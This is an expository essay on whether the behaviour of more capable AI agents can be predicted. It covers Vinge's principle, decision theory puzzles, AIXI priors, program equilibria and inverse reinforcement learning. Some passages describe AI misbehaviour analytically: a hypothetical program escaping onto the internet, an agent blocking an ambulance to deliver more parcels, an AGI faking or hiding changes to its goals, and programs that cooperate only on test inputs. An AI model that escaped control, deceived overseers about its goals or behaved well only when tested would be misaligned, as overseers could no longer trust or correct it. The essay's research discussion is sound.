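The weak point is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether one couldn't simply work through Deep Blue's computations on paper. In principle this would predict every move without any talent for chess, but it would be hopelessly slow. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, and a person working through one a minute would need about 190 years to cover 100 million. The method would still work, though, and someone with a copy of the program and a faster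 computer could have the answer before Deep Blue moved. Arbital allows for this by saying that the programmer gives up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof contains no such condition. To exclude the person with the copy, he would have to limit the predictor's time and equipment, or count the person and the computer together as one smarter system.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly concede that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, though the prediction would take far more computation than the choice.

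The proof also assumes that the person can predict all or nearly all of the decisions. A novice can see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen or deliver an obvious checkmate, but this doesn't make the novice a grandmaster. Someone could predict 90% of a stronger player's moves and still lose every game because of the other 10%. In some simple settings, an ordinary person can predict even a superhuman player. In noughts and crosses, most people know how to play perfectly, and whenever only one move avoids defeat, they know that a perfect player will make it.

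Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-random forecasts, and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) limits the claim to predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) went further, marking the proof as not rigorous, noting that it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence, and acknowledging that it leaves room for imperfect but good enough predictions. They then asked how much predictability is sufficient, which a proof about perfect prediction can't answer.

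In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a person who has no more time or computing power than a more capable agent still can't reliably foresee every act that makes it more capable. But this limit doesn't justify Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will forever be impossible. Nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves, for example, but none of the moves it could make on a chessboard would have hurt anyone.

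An agent that knows the forecast and gains by defying it can be unpredictable even if it is no smarter than the observer. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a result that a computer can't perfectly forecast an economy whose members know the computer's forecasting program. Someone predicting an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors has the same problem if the opponent has read the prediction.

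Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to extend the limit from acts to outcomes. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's behaviour would stay within the target set, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. Their assumption is plausible for a close decision that depends on reasons one hasn't yet considered, but much less plausible for broad outcomes. The friend driving to the airport hasn't decided on most of the turns, but can already be almost sure of not deciding to drive into the sea. The argument may rule out certainty about outcomes, which safety engineers seldom have anyway.

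### Behind the "opaque wall"

Vinge originally made a stronger claim, writing in 1993 that the arrival of superhuman intelligence puts "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things are unknowable. Several writers objected in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies from 1998. Bostrom thought the claim very strong, since it means we know little about such a future and can't find out more. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could anticipate how their present actions would affect it.

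Bostrom suggested predicting the future from the values of superintelligent agents. If such agents can reshape the world as they like, it will come to match their values, whatever steps they take. He called each such end state an attractor. Listing the values that the builders of the first superintelligence were likely to give it would therefore produce a fairly short list of possible futures. But he admitted that even an observer who knew which value it would have might not know what the world would look like. It may be very hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure.

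The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that an event is partly predictable whenever we can do better than assign every possibility the same probability. Nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but a forecaster could still give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. Nielsen proposed starting by ruling things out. Physicists have good reason to think that nothing, including a superintelligence, can send a signal faster than light. In 1982, two groups used only physics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So we can learn more about the limits on future agents without knowing what technology they will have. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could predict social and political institutions, which are already hard to predict.

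The economist Robin Hanson criticised Vinge's comparison of humans facing a superintelligence to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason in general terms about minds unlike their own. He expected our ability to foresee the future to decline gradually, with no sharp cutoff. Vinge's reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which is compatible with most of what his critics had said.

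*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) argues that some features of the outcome become more predictable as a system becomes more powerful. A chess program with enormous computing power is harder to predict move by move than a weak one, but its victory is easier to predict. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about the current chess program Stockfish and extends it to AI that acts in the real world. The extension depends on the goal being known and achievable. Greater power doesn't help predict whether an agent will succeed at something that may be physically impossible, or which of two equally powerful agents will get its way.

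It can also be a mistake to conclude that we can't predict something because we don't know its details. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) quotes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that a Stone Age thinker who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one. Häggström compares this with an argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls it baseless to expect machines smarter than us by 2030 because nobody can specify the operations that would produce them. He replies that her argument proves too much. Taleb's remark is true of someone who predicts the wheel in full detail, but a person could predict that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads without knowing how, just as the airport passenger doesn't need to know the route.

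### One more parcel

An outcome-level prediction based on a utility function covers only what the function scores. For example, an agent that plans deliveries in a city might value only the number of parcels delivered by the evening. One of its two possible plans delivers 100 parcels and harms nobody. The other delivers 101, but a van has to stop in front of a hospital, where it blocks an ambulance. The agent chooses the second plan because it delivers one more parcel.

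An observer who knew the agent's utility function and trusted its competence would correctly predict that it would deliver many parcels. But the observer couldn't tell from this whether the agent's behaviour would be friendly, because blocking the ambulance doesn't change the number of parcels delivered. If the agent could deliver 100 parcels with or without blocking the ambulance, it would be indifferent between the two plans, and even perfect knowledge of its utilities wouldn't show which it would choose.

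Greater capability can make this worse. A less capable agent might never think of stopping outside the hospital, and would choose the harmless plan because it was the best one it had found. After an upgrade, the agent finds the plan that involves stopping there and becomes dangerous, even though the forecast that it will deliver many parcels is now more reliable.

An agent may have reason to act even in parts of the world it doesn't care about. The delivery agent, for example, may park on the road outside the hospital even if it is indifferent to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares study such cases in a mathematical model that divides the world into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum. They prove that acting in such a region never lowers the agent's utility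 if it uses only resources that the rest of its plan leaves idle and gets all of them back along with something extra. If the extra resources are useful elsewhere, the agent has a reason to act in that region.

The designers could subtract a penalty *c* from the agent's utility for blocking an ambulance. If the agent is sure that the second plan will block one, any penalty above 1 makes it choose the harmless plan. But if it thinks an ambulance has only a 1% chance of arriving, the second plan is worth 101 − 0.01*c*, and the penalty has to exceed 100 to change its choice. The observer again needs to know the agent's credences to predict whether a given penalty will work. The penalty also wouldn't deter the agent from a plan that delivers 102 parcels and blocks a fire engine.

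### Options the observer never considered

The designers can penalise only the kinds of harm they think of. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't consider all its possible strategies, and so can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice can be sure it won't knock the board over.

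In a game as small as noughts and crosses, a person can contain even a perfect player. But any computer that plays a game is also part of the physical world. In a deliberately far-fetched example, Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio transmitter, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Someone who lists only the legal moves may therefore miss the actions that matter.

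An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can achieve its goal by a method we wouldn't recognise as a solution even if we saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century might understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't show them why it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. Asking to see the plan first therefore wouldn't protect them.

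Yampolskiy quotes arguments from Arbital on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and new ways to exploit it have often surprised people, so we should expect a capable agent to find more. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. The opposing argument is that we understand some domains very well. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Nielsen's limits from physics are similarly reliable, but they allow many actions, including parking outside a hospital.

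A system that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them with strategies they didn't foresee. Yudkowsky points out that such a system may search a part of the space of strategies that people find hard to search, and he thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms that do surprising things.

### Approving an agent without knowing its acts

According to Arbital, Vinge's principle is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. People who build an agent more capable than themselves therefore have to decide whether to run it without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. The same applies to an AI that designs its successor or rewrites its own code.

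Deep Blue's programmers managed this for chess by reasoning about how the program searched through possible continuations of the game. They could conclude that it was trying to win, and searching effectively, without working out any particular move. For the delivery agent, a designer could look for a property that holds for every plan the agent might choose. If the software discards all plans that stop a van outside the hospital before it compares the number of parcels, then no plan it selects will do so, provided that its map is right and the drivers follow the plan. The designer doesn't have to predict the route. (Researchers have tried to make this kind of reasoning about successors mathematically precise.)

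This guarantees only the property that the designer specified. The agent could still send so many vans down the road to the hospital that the ambulance gets stuck in traffic. To rule that out, the designer would have to specify the result, an unobstructed ambulance, and then depend on the agent's ability to predict traffic. The designer also has to know that the software discards the forbidden plans before it compares the rest. Deep Blue's programmers could check its search procedure because they had written it.

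## What if the utility function is known but the decision procedure is not?

Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, an observer of an opaque agent may know its goal but not its decision procedure. Two agents with the same utility function and information can act differently, even if both maximise expected utility. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

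The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor, who has already left, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. We assume that the agent's utility equals the dollars it gets.

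Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. An agent that takes one box has probably met a predictor who foresaw this, and the same holds for an agent that takes two:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause, and nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is *q*, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

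With these sums of money, an evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could do well enough in real life by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose.

The formula Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*) does not settle which agent is maximising expected utility, because its result depends on how we divide the world into states. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking two boxes has the higher expected utility. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the expected utility is 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a remedy by the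 philosopher David Lewis, who allowed only states that specify how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. That restriction yields the causal answer, but a defender of evidential decision theory has no reason to accept the restriction.

### Telling the theories apart

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result. The predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on an accurate model of that procedure, so the agent supposes that a different output would have led to a different prediction, and it takes one box.

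Two other puzzles also separate the theories. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, and so does a functional agent, because the lesion does not contain a model of its reasoning. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe, it gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential agents would not pay. The driver can usually tell this in advance and leaves them in the desert.

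| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | In the city with the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Takes one box | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't pay |
| Causal | Takes both | Smokes | Doesn't pay |
| Functional | Takes one box | Smokes | Pays |

All three agents behave alike when their acts correlate only with things those acts cause, as in most everyday decisions. An observer could therefore watch an agent make thousands of ordinary choices without learning which theory it follows. The difference would appear only when another party predicted the agent or reasoned as it did.

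Dilemmas between identical agents are more realistic for software than for people, because developers can run many copies of one program. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Agents that follow causal decision theory defect, since neither can affect what the other does, and get $1,000 each. Agents that follow evidential or functional decision theory cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. An observer who knows only that both agents want money can't predict whether they will cooperate, or whether each will get $1,000 or $1,000,000.

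Even knowing which decision theory an agent follows may not be enough to predict what it will do. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents an agent's decision theory and its subjective model of the world as separate variables, and the act depends on both. For example, some philosophers argue that an evidential agent that knows its own beliefs and desires will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. According to this argument, known as the tickle defence, those beliefs and desires caused both the agent's choice and the prediction, so once it knows them, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that an agent may not know how its beliefs and desires produce its choices, in which case its choice still gives it some evidence.

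A causal agent may likewise take one box if it believes it might be the predictor's simulation. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulated participant could not tell that it was a simulation. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to being the simulation and cares how much the real participant gets. Taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if it is real. Taking one box is therefore better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

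A causal agent's choice also depends on when it learns of the puzzle. If it learns before the predictor examines it, and can bind itself to take one box, it will, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill that box. If it learns afterwards, it takes both.

Sjölander finds that decision theorists have reached no consensus on the correct theory after decades of debate. If they agreed, an observer might guess that a very capable agent would follow that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do, and people who take one box usually leave richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the puzzle rewards irrationality. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who takes one box gets the million, but he still calls the choice irrational. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people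 in the rationality community, which grew up online around Yudkowsky's writing, take functional decision theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Agents that follow the same decision theory can still differ in how far ahead they search. Suppose an agent manages a fish pond and wants the largest total catch. It can empty the pond, which gives a catch of 5 now and nothing later, or leave some fish to breed, which gives 3 now and 10 later. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 5 with 3 and empties the pond, while an agent that looks two steps ahead compares 5 with 13 and leaves some fish.

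Looking further ahead can change the agent's choice and then change it back. Suppose that leaving the fish also leads to a disease in the third period, which takes 20 off the agent's total. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 5 with 3 + 10 − 20 = −7, and empties the pond as the most short-sighted agent does. To predict the choice, an observer has to know how far ahead the agent looks. An upgrade that only deepens the agent's search can reverse its behaviour without changing its goal.

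An observer who sees the agent empty the pond might conclude that it is impatient, meaning that it can look two steps ahead but counts later fish for less. If an impatient agent multiplies the later catch by a factor *d*, it leaves some fish when 3 + 10*d* > 5, or *d* > 0.2. In the version without the disease, an agent with *d* = 0.1 empties the pond, just as an agent that looks only one step ahead does. If the later catch rises from 10 to 1,000, the impatient agent leaves some fish, but the short-sighted agent still empties the pond because it never considers the later catch.

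One could describe the short-sighted agent as a perfect maximiser of the present catch. This description fits its choices as well as the original, but the utility function attributed to it would then change whenever someone gave the agent a faster computer.

### Credences from before any evidence

Two reasonable agents that have seen the same plentiful evidence should come to believe roughly the same things. But when agents choose their own actions, their initial beliefs determine what evidence they collect, so their beliefs may not converge at all. An observer therefore can't always avoid having to read an agent's credences by making sure that it has seen plenty of evidence.

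The standard theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to maximise its total reward. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, gives some weight to every environment a computer program could simulate, and more weight to environments with shorter programs. After each observation, AIXI updates these weights and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer can run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs, but researchers use it as a model of a perfectly rational learner.

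The length of a program depends on the programming language, which AIXI's designer sets by choosing a universal Turing machine. The choice makes little difference if the task is only to predict a sequence of symbols, because changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. For any policy that a computer could follow, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than some small amount ε.

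The proof assumes that total reward is scaled between 0 and 1, and that the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior by adding one hostile environment to an ordinary prior. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever.

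Suppose ε is 0.01. The construction makes the hostile environment 100 times as probable as the ordinary prior, so the agent's credence that departing from the policy is safe is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even if departing safely would earn the maximum reward of 1, the expected value of departing is at most about 0.0099. Following the policy is worth more than 0.01, so the agent follows it.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while the agent follows the policy, the hostile environment and the ordinary prior give the same predictions, so no observation is evidence against the threat. The agent may learn to predict accurately what will happen to it without ever learning that it could safely act differently. If the policy is "do nothing" and this earns a modest reward, the agent will do nothing. It deviates only when the policy's expected future reward falls to ε or below, since deviating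 then risks little.

If the agent's utility depends only on a fixed number of steps, the result covers every policy, even those no computer could follow. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for such agents, under which all actions have the same expected utility, so behaviour depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limited time and memory, from acting at all.

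Dewey's construction fitted a utility function to behaviour that the observer already knew. Here the reward is fixed, and the prior is chosen to fit the behaviour instead. An observer who knows that an agent maximises reward perfectly, but knows nothing about its prior, can therefore rule out very little of what it might do.

Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, and nobody has shown that a real system has one. But it is hard to say what makes a prior natural. One suggestion is that the language it is based on should translate easily to and from a standard language. For ε = 0.01, translating in one direction takes only 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes a constant number of bits plus roughly the length of the policy's description, which is short for a policy such as "do nothing".

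The result extends to other agents that learn by updating a prior, with some exceptions. For example, it does not hold in a class of environments where, roughly speaking, no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent keeps looking further ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead can still learn to predict sequences well, because it ignores threats about the future. Designers can also make the agent explore more than it calculates is best, but then it will sometimes try actions that it expects to be very bad or dangerous.

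### Programs that read each other

The forecast can also change when agents have insight into one another. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does. If the players are opaque to each other and treat each other's choices as independent of their own, both defect.

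In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea of this program goes back at least to 1984.

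The equilibrium is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the programs are no longer identical and the other program defects, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this by proving theorems about each other. They can cooperate without identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

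One program of this kind, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. DupocBot's code guarantees that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists.

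A program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its code is known. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Both programs are only a few lines long, yet in 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues listed the result of a game between them as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

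Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. An observer who knows the payoffs and knows the programs can read each other therefore has more possible outcomes to consider than if they couldn't.

Most agents will be able to learn only part of one another's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this partial knowledge may not help at all. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the programs observed nothing about each other. For example, if the opponent observes only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, a player can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater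 transparency led to more cooperation, although they haven't proved that it always would. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that observe only how similar they are to each other.

Some game theorists doubt that cooperation in this setting is rational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Ken Binmore analysed a similar case and rejected cooperation. Part of the disagreement may be about who is choosing. The player maximises expected utility when choosing a program to submit, and the program then simply compares two pieces of code. Even a causal decision theorist can submit a cooperative program, because the choice of program causally affects what the opponent does. To predict how the game will go, an observer needs to know what the players want and which programs they expect to face.

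### An agent that changes its own utility function

If other agents can read an agent's utility function, the agent may benefit from changing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. In one of their examples, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice foresees that the AGI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has done so, so she treats it badly.

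Suppose that good treatment is worth 10 to the AGI and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. With its original utility function it gets 0, because Alice doesn't believe the promise. If it visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, giving the reward lowers its utility by 3 and withholding it lowers its utility by 5, so it will give the reward. Alice can see this and treats it well. By its original utility function, the AGI ends up with 10 − 3 = 7.

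An observer who knew only the original utility function would wrongly predict that the AGI would keep the reward once Alice had treated it well. An observer who also knew that Alice could read the utility function and that the AGI could change it might predict both the change and the payment. The original function helps to explain the change, but the new one determines what the AGI does afterwards.

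Working out which change an agent will make can be hard. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing. An agent can also end up worse off by making itself unable to lie. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers who know that the AGI can't lie will take its silence as a sign of weakness and destroy the castle when it is weak. If they know that it can lie, they can't tell whether the castle is weak, so they only raid the surrounding fields.

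The argument applies only to an agent that cares how others treat it and whose utility function those others can at least partly observe. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to make such a change. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition for survival might push many agents towards nearly the same utility function. Such agents would be easier to predict from their circumstances than from their original goals. This convergence depends on strong assumptions, including that all the agents have the same technology and don't agree to limit the competition.

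An agent that changes its utility function to influence a partner must show the change to that partner, but it could hide it from everyone else, so an outside observer might not see it. The agent would also usually serve its original goal better by convincing others that it had changed without actually changing. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake, and mention that an agent might hide a mechanism to restore its old goal later.

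Whether an agent needs to change its utility function to keep a promise depends on its decision theory. If Alice can predict what it will do, an agent that follows functional decision theory can keep its promise for the same reason that it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent that follows causal decision theory has to bind itself in advance, for example by adding the penalty to its utility function. An observer who only sees an agent pay Alice can't tell whether it has changed its utility function or follows a different decision theory.

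## Can an agent's utility function be worked out from what it does?

An observer who sees an agent keep a promise may not know why it did so. Machine learning researchers study the general form of this problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward, inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function (a rule that gives the reward for each step) that would explain it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, uses the example of self-driving cars. To write a reward function for good driving, an engineer would have to list everything that matters, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, and weight each one. It may be easier to watch good drivers and infer the weights.

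Most of this work describes the world as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This discounted sum is the agent's utility function over histories. A policy here only has to give an action for each state.

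Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal, and found many. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every step earns 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy earns a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. More observation doesn't rule out a constant reward because, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with a constant reward may do exactly what an agent with a real goal would do.

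Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a constant reward, under which the margin is zero. But if the agent is in fact close to indifferent, the rule picks the wrong function. The same problem remains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which penalises reward functions that make untried actions look optimal, then picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform some policy known to be much worse. The demonstrations don't show that this policy is worse, so someone has to know it already.

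### Shaping a reward without changing behaviour

Some changes to a reward function do not affect behaviour. The best-known kind came out of attempts to speed up training. In one such attempt, in 1998, two researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

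Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to give such hints safely. The trainer attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This leaves the best behaviour unchanged because the extra rewards add up to the same total for every course of action open to the agent in s₀. In a history that runs through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because the agent discounts it once. The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, the Φ(s₂) terms cancel one step later, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains.

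Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* work through a small version of the bicycle problem without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step forward also gets a bonus of 3 and a step back gets none, going forward and back again gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect reward for ever without reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state forward, a step back also loses 3. The round trip then gives −2, the same as with no bonus.

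An observer doesn't need to tell R from R′ to predict the agent's actions, because the same actions are optimal under both in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping and rescaling are the only transformations guaranteed to preserve the best policy when we know nothing more about the environment.

Econometricians face the same ambiguity when they infer people's payoffs from sequences of choices, such as when to replace an engine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) brings the two literatures together. It gives the theorem that, when rewards depend only on the state and the action, behaviour in one environment identifies them only up to shaping, however much data the observer has.

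In that version the ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions, because the shaped reward has the old environment's transition probabilities built into it. Suppose an agent gets 1 for pressing a left-hand button, which opens room A, and 0 for pressing a right-hand button, which opens room B. An observer could equally well suppose that pressing left earns −4 and leaving room A earns 5, which also totals 1. If someone then swaps the rooms, the agent still presses left, but the observer calculates −4 for left and 5 for right, and wrongly predicts that it will press right.

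### Which ambiguities spoil a forecast

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Data about an agent are enough to answer a question if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer, since it then doesn't matter which one is true. The paper works out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of several kinds. Nearly all of these kinds are enough to predict what an optimal agent would do in the same environment, but they often aren't enough to answer other questions.

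A record of an optimal agent's behaviour puts almost no limit on the rewards in states it never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that choose partly at random, whose behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and any change on events that never occur. For example, if an agent has never had the key to the medicine cabinet, we can't tell from its record what it would do with the key.

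When an action can lead to several next states, an agent's behaviour reveals only the average reward over them. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which can act at once or ask for approval, knows that permission exists in 80% of cases. Acting is worth 10 with permission and −20 without, or 4 on average, and asking is worth 6, so the agent asks. Acting also averages 4 for a second agent, which values it at 5 with permission and 0 without, and that agent asks just as reliably. If permission rises to 95% of cases, acting is worth 8.5 to the first agent, which stops asking, but only 4.75 to the second, which keeps asking.

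Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily wide. If we assign any number to each action whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives each of those actions exactly its assigned number as its average reward in the new environment. The theorem relies on rewards being able to depend on the next state, as the approval agent's do. If the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and the action, this source of ambiguity disappears, but another remains, as in the buttons example.

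An agent that makes random mistakes reveals more about its rewards than a perfect maximiser does. A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and asking is worth 2 more than acting, the odds of asking are e² to 1, so the agent asks 88% of the time. An observer who knows β can work back from the 88% to the difference of 2. If the agent always asks, the observer learns only that asking is worth more. Skalse and colleagues find the same when people compare two pieces of behaviour. An observer can work out how much better one is from noisy judgements, but only which is better from error-free ones. This requires the observer to be right about the form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real choices follow any such model exactly.

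Recent papers mostly deal with the remaining ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing among the candidate reward functions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula that yields a different reward function for every way of assigning long-run values to states, and favours sparse ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation that leaves only one candidate. One reward function that always fits such an agent is the logarithm of the probability that it takes each action. This function is convenient for statistics, but it only restates the agent's behaviour.

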